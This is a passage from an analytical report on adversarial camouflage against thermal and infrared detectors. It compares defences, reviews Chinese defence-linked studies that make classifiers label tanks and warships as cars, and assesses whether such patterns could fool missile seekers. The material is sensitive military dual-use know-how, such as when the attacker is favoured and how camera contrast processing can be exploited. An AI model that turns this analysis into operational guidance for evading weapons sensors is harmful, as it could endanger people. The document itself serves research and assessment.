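*Thermal Topology Collapse*, which presents one smooth cold pattern for everybody (UPPA), reports a very different result. Adversarial training cut the pattern's ASR against YOLOv3 on the MFNet images from 86.21 to 28.16 per cent. When the team searched for a new pattern against the retrained detector, the ASR rose to 36.89 per cent. A defence that marks a suspicious area and fills it in left an ASR of 66.09 per cent. The team used the defence's "non-blind" form, which is normally given the patch's location, so finding the patch was probably not the difficulty. The paper's explanation is that smooth, coarse shapes blend into the body's own heat pattern and don't stand out as fine texture does.

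### Why the results differ so much

The table collects the ASRs. All but the last row come from digital tests.

| Defence and attack | Detector | Attack remade for the defence? | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Tsinghua clothing (2026) | YOLOv9 | No | 86.38% | 75.10% |
| Adversarial training, UPPA | YOLOv3 | No | 86.21% | 28.16% |
| Adversarial training, UPPA | YOLOv3 | Yes | 86.21% | 36.89% |
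| Grey order added to SALC, insulating patch | YOLOv8 | Apparently | 71.39% | 65.63% |
| DIFFender, insulating patch | YOLOv3 | No | 84.4% | 14.8% |
| DIFFender, unified patch, filmed from the front | YOLOv3 | No | 76.6% | 19.5% |

The Tsinghua and UPPA experiments differ most obviously in their training mix. One in ten of Tsinghua's training images showed the attack, compared with five in six of UPPA's. Zhu and colleagues kept Tsinghua's share low because AP on clean images fell by more than 10 per cent when they raised it to two or three in ten.

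The UPPA team doesn't report how its retrained detector performed on clean images, but its percentages give some indication. The results for the original detector and the filling-in defence correspond to whole numbers of people out of 174. Both results for the retrained detector fit 103 people, and one of them, 36.89 per cent, does not fit 174. If the team counted only people whom each detector had found without the pattern, the retrained detector found 41 per cent fewer people in ordinary clothes. It would then have found 74 people wearing the original pattern, compared with 24 for the old detector, but missed 71 of the 174 people when they wore ordinary clothes. The team may instead have tested the retrained detector on fewer images. Its accuracy on clean images would show which explanation is right.

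Training on patches doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. In the Japanese study, Strack and colleagues saw clean AP rise by about 1.6 points. They used a separate class for patches and many kinds of random square, which may have stopped the network from treating dark squares as a sign of a person. Their detector was also YOLOv5, and no team has tried the three training recipes on the same detector and images.

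Differences in how far the attackers adapted can't explain why retraining protected so poorly against Tsinghua's clothing pattern. The pattern stayed the same after retraining, which favours the defender, yet it still succeeded three times out of four. A more likely reason is the strength of the original attack. Tsinghua's white-box pattern could exploit the network in ways that a small share of training images doesn't correct, while UPPA came from a weaker black-box search. UPPA's 36.89 per cent is therefore what a weak attacker could recover, and an attacker with the retrained weights might recover more.

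The group tested its defences only against the pattern optimised for YOLOv9, but a real attacker would probably have to use a pattern optimised on other networks, like Tsinghua's ensemble coat. The group could run the retrained detector on its existing film of eight volunteers, which includes random and ordinary clothing, to measure both the protection against a real garment and the loss of ordinary detections.

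## Infrared seekers and military reconnaissance in Chinese research

The attacks and defences described so far used commercial cameras, mostly within about 10 metres of a person or car, and none involved a weapon. An infrared seeker, the sensor and processing system in a missile's nose, may first detect its target from kilometres away and approach it at hundreds of metres a second. There appears to be no openly published physical trial of an adversarial pattern against a seeker. Chinese institutions with defence links have instead published digital tests on photographs of military equipment and on infrared images of very small targets.

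### Tanks and warships relabelled as cars

*Adversarial Patch Attack Based Camouflage And Deception Method* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect valuable targets from automated reconnaissance. The five researchers work at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology in Beijing, which develops rockets and missiles for the Chinese state, and they published the study in a Chinese journal on missiles and space vehicles. The study's military purpose is unusually explicit, but it does not mention infrared images.

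The main images came from a contest organised by the National University of Defense Technology and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control. They show 20 kinds of target, including helicopters, early-warning aircraft, amphibious assault ships, tanks and howitzers. The team used 26,200 images for training and 1,200 for testing, and added ordinary photographs of cars from the Stanford Cars collection. It attacked classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, instead of detectors, which also have to find the object. The patch was meant to make the classifier label a tank or a ship as a civilian car:

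$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \alpha L_{\text{ori}}$$

The term $L_{\text{target}}$ pulls the image towards the chosen wrong label, and $L_{\text{ori}}$ pushes it away from the correct one. The team set $\alpha$, the weight on $L_{\text{ori}}$, to 0.25. When the team removed $L_{\text{target}}$, the classifier still made mistakes but never chose "car".

The patch was a circle placed at random in the picture. The table gives results for patches computed on VGG, an older convolutional network, and tested on a joint classifier built from VGG and the newer ResNet. Strength is the largest change to any pixel.

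| Share of picture covered | Strength | Correct label | Labelled as a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 95.7% | Not reported |
| 60% | 10 | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 60 | 42.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 60 | 27.7% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 60 | 6.0% | 42.5% |

Yang and colleagues give the last figure as 38.2 per cent in the text, but their tables imply 42.5. By either figure, the disguise worked only when the circle covered more than about a third of the picture. Confusing the classifier was much easier. Even the faintest patches, whatever their size, cut accuracy to about 48 per cent, almost exactly half the starting value. This may be because the joint score averages the two networks, and a faint patch defeated VGG completely but barely affected ResNet.

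The study has no random patch as a control, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from disturbing 60 per cent of a picture in any way. The simulated patch would also be hard to make. Beihang's simulation replaced the covered pixels with the grey of a real material, whereas the launch-vehicle team adds its patch to the picture:

$$X_{\text{adv}} = M\odot p + X_{\text{ori}}$$

Here $X_{\text{ori}}$ is the original picture, $p$ the patch and $M$ the mask that cuts out the circle. The tank remains visible under the circle, as if through tinted glass, and part of the circle may lie on the sky or the ground, neither of which paint on the tank could produce.

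In a second experiment, closer to reconnaissance, the team put patches covering less than 2 per cent of each ship's bounding box into optical overhead images and ran the detector YOLOv5 on them at a confidence threshold of 0.7. Recall, the share of ships found, fell from 33.7 to 16.2 per cent. That is an attack success rate of about 52 per cent, if the rate means the relative loss of recall. The detector already missed about two-thirds of the ships without patches, so the attack was tested against a weak detector.

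### Targets a few pixels wide

A distant aircraft or vehicle may cover only a few pixels of an infrared image. Networks for such targets usually mark the target's pixels instead of drawing a box, and researchers score them by the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked and true pixels. With so few pixels, a small error lowers the score sharply. If a target is three pixels square and the network marks a same-sized square one pixel to the side, the two squares share six of the 12 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is only 0.5.

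In *Adversarial Defense Technology for Small Infrared Targets* (2024), Yu, Xue and colleagues at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute attacked networks of this type in simulation to train a defence. They used 1,367 infrared images, about two thirds of them with a single target. Their attack changes every pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255. It uses ResNet18, a general image network, and makes that network's internal results for the changed image differ as much as possible from those for the clean one. In the deepest layer, it instead makes one to three randomly chosen empty areas resemble the target. The attacked networks can therefore miss the real target and mark a false one.

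The defence is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator estimates a correction that should cancel the disturbance. The discriminator learns to distinguish real attacked images from imitations made by combining clean images with that correction, and its output is used to train the generator. After training, the generator alone filters each image before detection.

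Yu and colleagues tested the filter against their own attack and six standard ones. It restored at least 75 per cent of every detection network's clean-image accuracy. When applied to clean images, it lowered accuracy by 7 per cent in the worst case and by less than 5 per cent in the others. They report no attack designed with knowledge of the filter, which would be a harder test.

Like the pixel attack in Beihang's retraining tests, this attack needs access to the digital image, so it provides little evidence about objects that a target could carry. An attacker outside the missile can change only the scene, and a target four pixels long is too small to show a pattern.

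Ordinary disturbances may matter more at this size. At Dalian University of Technology, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework*, simulated noise, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. They measured the damage by the relative corruption error:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{clean}}-\text{IoU}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{IoU}_{\text{clean}}}$$

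where $\text{IoU}_{\text{cor}}$ is the score on the disturbed images. DNANet, one of the strongest earlier networks, lost 78 per cent of its score to random noise, 62 per cent to motion blur and 41 per cent to a change of contrast. A missile in flight vibrates and turns quickly, so its images could suffer from all three, although nobody in this study recorded images in flight.

Liu and colleagues trained their network with a variant of adversarial training. A second network chooses the kind and strength of disturbance for each image and is rewarded when the detector's error rises. The detector trains on both the clean and the disturbed images. As it improves, the second network has to find more damaging disturbances.

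Averaged over nine kinds of disturbance, the new network's IoU was modestly higher than that of the best rival, ISNet, at 43.28 per cent compared with 41.67. The new network lost a larger share of its clean-image score than ISNet did, because it started higher. The abstract reports an improvement of 21.96 per cent, which must come from a different comparison. On clean images the network found almost the same share of targets as DNANet, about 95 per cent, but had twice the rate of false alarms.

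The team left out weather because it believed weather hardly affects infrared imaging. That is doubtful for a seeker, because kilometres of cloud, fog or humid air absorb much of a target's radiation.

### Five kilometres in twenty seconds

The number of pixels on a target matters more than the distance in metres. If a sensor has $N$ pixels across a field of view of $\theta$ radians, a target of width $W$ at distance $R$ covers

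$$n \approx \frac{W N}{R\,\theta}$$

pixels. The table applies this to an invented seeker with 256 pixels across a narrow 3-degree view, which approaches a car 4.5 metres long at 250 metres a second. The third column shows a detail one tenth as long as the car.

| Distance | Length of the car | Detail of 45 centimetres | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 4 pixels | 0.4 pixels | 20 s |
| 2 km | 11 pixels | 1 pixel | 8 s |
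| 1 km | 22 pixels | 2 pixels | 4 s |
| 500 m | 44 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 s |
| 200 m | 110 pixels | 11 pixels | 0.8 s |

For most of the flight, this seeker could not resolve a pattern on the car. Detection then depends on the car's average contrast with the ground, which a pattern of dark and light areas changes only a little. Tsinghua's 2026 coat lost its effect beyond 8 metres, the distance at which the wearer appeared about 170 pixels tall in a camera like the one used for the training images. The car would reach that size in the seeker's image at about 130 metres, half a second before impact.

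By then, the missile has usually been following the target for some time. A human operator or the launching aircraft often selects the target before launch, so the seeker only has to keep it in view. Many trackers follow a bright region or a stored outline without classifying the object. A pattern that lowers a network's confidence that it has detected a car doesn't necessarily disrupt these trackers, and its sharp edges could even make the target easier to follow.

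A seeker that does run a neural network can also use a lower threshold than a street camera, because it can predict roughly where the target will be in the next image and search only a small window there. Suppose a low threshold produces one false box in every 100 full images. If the window covers one fiftieth of the image, and false boxes are equally likely everywhere, only about one image in 5,000 would have a false box inside the window. The seeker could then accept low-scoring detections that a street system would have to reject, and an attack that only pushes scores below 0.7 would fail.

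Other conditions favour the attacker. After launch, no one checks a self-guided missile's images for strange shapes. The missile has only seconds to correct an error, and its small onboard computer has to work quickly. If the seeker must find a target by itself at the end of its flight, such as one of several vehicles in a column, the network has to decide from a small image without an earlier track. An adversarial pattern seems most likely to matter in this case, but the published trials don't include it.

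The viewing angle also differs, since missiles aimed at vehicles often dive from above, while Tsinghua filmed its full-size cars from a tripod at most 2 metres high. Drone trials, such as those of the Academy of Military Science's printed vehicle patch, come closer to a missile's view, but commercial drones hover or fly slowly and carry cameras like those in the other trials. The published results probably apply better to a cheap attack drone with such a camera than to a guided missile.

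### A colder sensor in another band

Most cameras in the published trials record wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres and work without cooling. Many missile seekers record 3 to 5 micrometres, where hot engine parts and exhaust gases stand out. Wien's law gives the wavelength at which an ideal radiator emits most strongly:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{2898}{T}$$

with $\lambda_{\max}$ in micrometres and $T$ in kelvin. The result is about 9.7 micrometres for a surface at 27 °C and 4.1 for metal at 427 °C.

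A surface at 27 °C radiates only about a thirtieth as much between 3 and 5 micrometres as between 8 and 14. To detect so little, manufacturers cool the sensor, often to around −196 °C, so that its own heat doesn't drown the signal. The faint signal changes faster with temperature, though. For each degree of warming, the radiation at wavelength $\lambda$ grows by a share of about

$$\frac{1}{B}\frac{dB}{dT} \approx \frac{14\,388}{\lambda T^2}$$

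where $B$ is the radiation from an ideal surface. Near 27 °C this is 1.6 per cent per degree at 10 micrometres and 4.0 per cent at 4 micrometres.

A seeker's cooled sensor could make insulating patterns either more or less effective. It can detect smaller temperature differences, so it might still pick up a pattern that has nearly faded for a street camera, but it would also show more of the target's real outline.

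Metal film that looks dark to an ordinary thermal camera could look light to a seeker when the film reflects the sun, because direct sunlight contains more energy between 3 and 5 micrometres than a surface at 27 °C emits in that band. The car stickers and emissivity panels were designed for the longer band that ordinary thermal cameras use, and the published trials did not record them in the shorter one.

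The difference in band also makes transfer harder. A pattern computed on Californian street images would have to work on a different network, in another band and from a new angle at the same time. The transfer tests described earlier usually changed only the network, and even then the success rate often fell sharply. An attacker without a captured seeker would also get no feedback on whether the pattern worked. These are strong advantages for the seeker's defender, although nobody has measured their combined effect.

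Some seekers, including those of several anti-tank missiles, use the longer band, and some cheaper munitions use uncooled cameras. The band itself offers these weapons little protection.

### Flares and the two meanings of *duikang*

Seeker designers have dealt for decades with a form of deliberate deception, the flares that aircraft drop to draw missiles away. A flare is a brighter target than the aircraft, so designers look for ways to tell the two apart. A flare at 1,700 °C emits most strongly near 1.5 micrometres, a much shorter wavelength than the peak for an aircraft's hot metal, and a seeker that compares two bands can detect the difference. A flare also slows down quickly and falls, while the aircraft flies on.

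Chinese engineers have published methods for recognising aircraft among flares in journals on aeronautics, ordnance and infrared technology. A 2019 method used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that combines evidence from several measured features. Later work used neural networks, including one from 2022 that uses both spatial and temporal information. This research covers separate burning decoys, not passive patterns attached to the target and optimised against the network.

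The distinction is easy to miss in Chinese because the word *duikang* (对抗) means both "adversarial", as in adversarial patch, and "confrontation" or "countermeasures" in the military sense. A paper with this word in its title may be about a patch computed against a neural network or a missile that can reject flares. Counting such titles would therefore greatly exaggerate how much Chinese research tests adversarial patterns against seekers.

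A seeker that resists flares is only partly protected against an adversarial pattern. Rules that reject an object because it is too hot or falls away would not reject a cool shape that moves with the vehicle. But methods that follow a target across many frames would probably help against both flares and patterns, because they don't depend on recognising the target in every frame.

### How a camera's own contrast processing amplifies heat

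A thermal sensor measures more levels of radiation than a screen can show, so the camera has to compress them into 256 greys. One common method, histogram equalisation, gives each level a grey according to its rank in the image:

$$s(r) = 255\cdot\frac{n(\le r)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels in the image and $n(\le r)$ the number that are no lighter than level $r$. This spreads the greys over the levels that most pixels have, which brings out detail in a dull scene.

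Histogram equalization can make a faint heat source look strong. Suppose the background fills 9,900 of an image's 10,000 pixels, at temperatures from 10 to 11 °C, while a warm stone fills 50 at 12 °C and a person fills 50 at 30 °C. The stone receives grey 254 and the person 255. The 18-degree difference between them almost disappears, while the background's one-degree range covers nearly the whole scale. Manufacturers reduce this effect by limiting how much of the scale a common temperature level can take up, but each pixel's grey still depends on everything else in view.

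Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey from Missouri University of Science and Technology, describe a study that used this weakness to attack three commercial thermal cameras. One was made by InfiRay, the brand Hu and co-authors used to film their smooth cold patches. According to the survey, equalisation and the correction of uneven sensor response can enlarge a local heat source until a detector mistakes it for an object. Mean average precision fell by roughly 50 per cent for pedestrian detection and by 45 per cent for a detector that combined colour and thermal images. In real-world tests, up to 100 per cent of pedestrians went undetected, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91 per cent of the time.

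These are maximum values reported second-hand, and the survey does not always describe the attacks accurately. It calls the Tsinghua bulb board a black-box attack suited to the roadside, although it was a white-box attack with a hand-held board. The mechanism is well understood, however, and it complicates the trials described earlier. When someone wearing warm or cold patches is close to the camera, the patches may also change the grey levels in the rest of the image. A study that reports only the detector's results cannot separate this effect from that of the pattern.

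Seeker designers can avoid much of the problem by feeding the network the sensor's raw measurements, since no human needs to look at the image. A weapon built around a commercial camera may receive only the processed image and so remain vulnerable. But the processing makes the effect of an attack hard to plan, because the image's grey levels also depend on the sky, the ground and any fires in view.

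### Employers, journals and a grant number

The launch-vehicle academy's study has the clearest defence link in this literature, because its authors work for a missile developer, state a military purpose and test military targets. The printed vehicle patch and the switchable panel also come from military institutions, but their published trials used cars and pedestrians.

Two of the five authors of Yu and colleagues' study work at the Shanghai institute. They collected the data and helped to interpret the results. The Shanghai Aerospace Science and Technology Innovation Foundation provided part of the funding. The paper states no military use, and its introduction mentions only "many fields" of application. Liu and colleagues list military surveillance alongside traffic monitoring and sea rescue. Such statements are common in papers on infrared detection and are no evidence that an army uses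 the work.

The Tsinghua clothing study of 2026 is harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge grant U2341228 from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main public funder of basic research. The U in the grant number marks a joint fund, which the NSFC finances with a partner such as a province, a company or a government body, and the 23 stands for 2023.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *2023年度国家自然科学基金联合基金项目申请受理、评审与资助情况综述*, an official review of the foundation's many joint funds in 2023, count 1,160 new projects worth almost 3.16 billion yuan. The Tsinghua grant, U2341228, may come from the Ye Qisun fund, named after a physicist who taught at Tsinghua. That fund offered 134 of the 343 research topics in the group of funds set up for particular industries. The review lists no individual grants, so it does not confirm that U2341228 belongs to the fund.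 It lists several partners of the industry funds, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons, and the civil aviation and weather authorities. It does not identify which of them co-finances the Ye Qisun fund, so the grant's second funder is also unconfirmed.

Even a confirmed link would not establish the purpose of the clothing. NSFC's *关于发布 2026 年度国家自然科学基金“叶企孙”科学基金项目指南的通告* (2026), the call for proposals to the Ye Qisun fund, offers an average of about 2.6 million yuan per project over four years. Some of its topics are plainly military, such as assessing damage from high-speed projectiles, or coatings that hide a ship's funnel from both radar and infrared sensors. Others concern humanoid robots on the Moon, chip-making equipment and nuclear waste storage.

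The aviation industry's section of an earlier call, NSFC's *“叶企孙”科学基金* (2024), lists 15 topics, each with a contact person. The topics include hypersonic flight, cooperation between aircraft in combat and the brain states of pilots, but none concerns deceiving a thermal detector. The list suggests that the aviation industry helps choose the fund's topics, but it doesn't show who pays for them. It was also published a year after the year in the Tsinghua grant's number.
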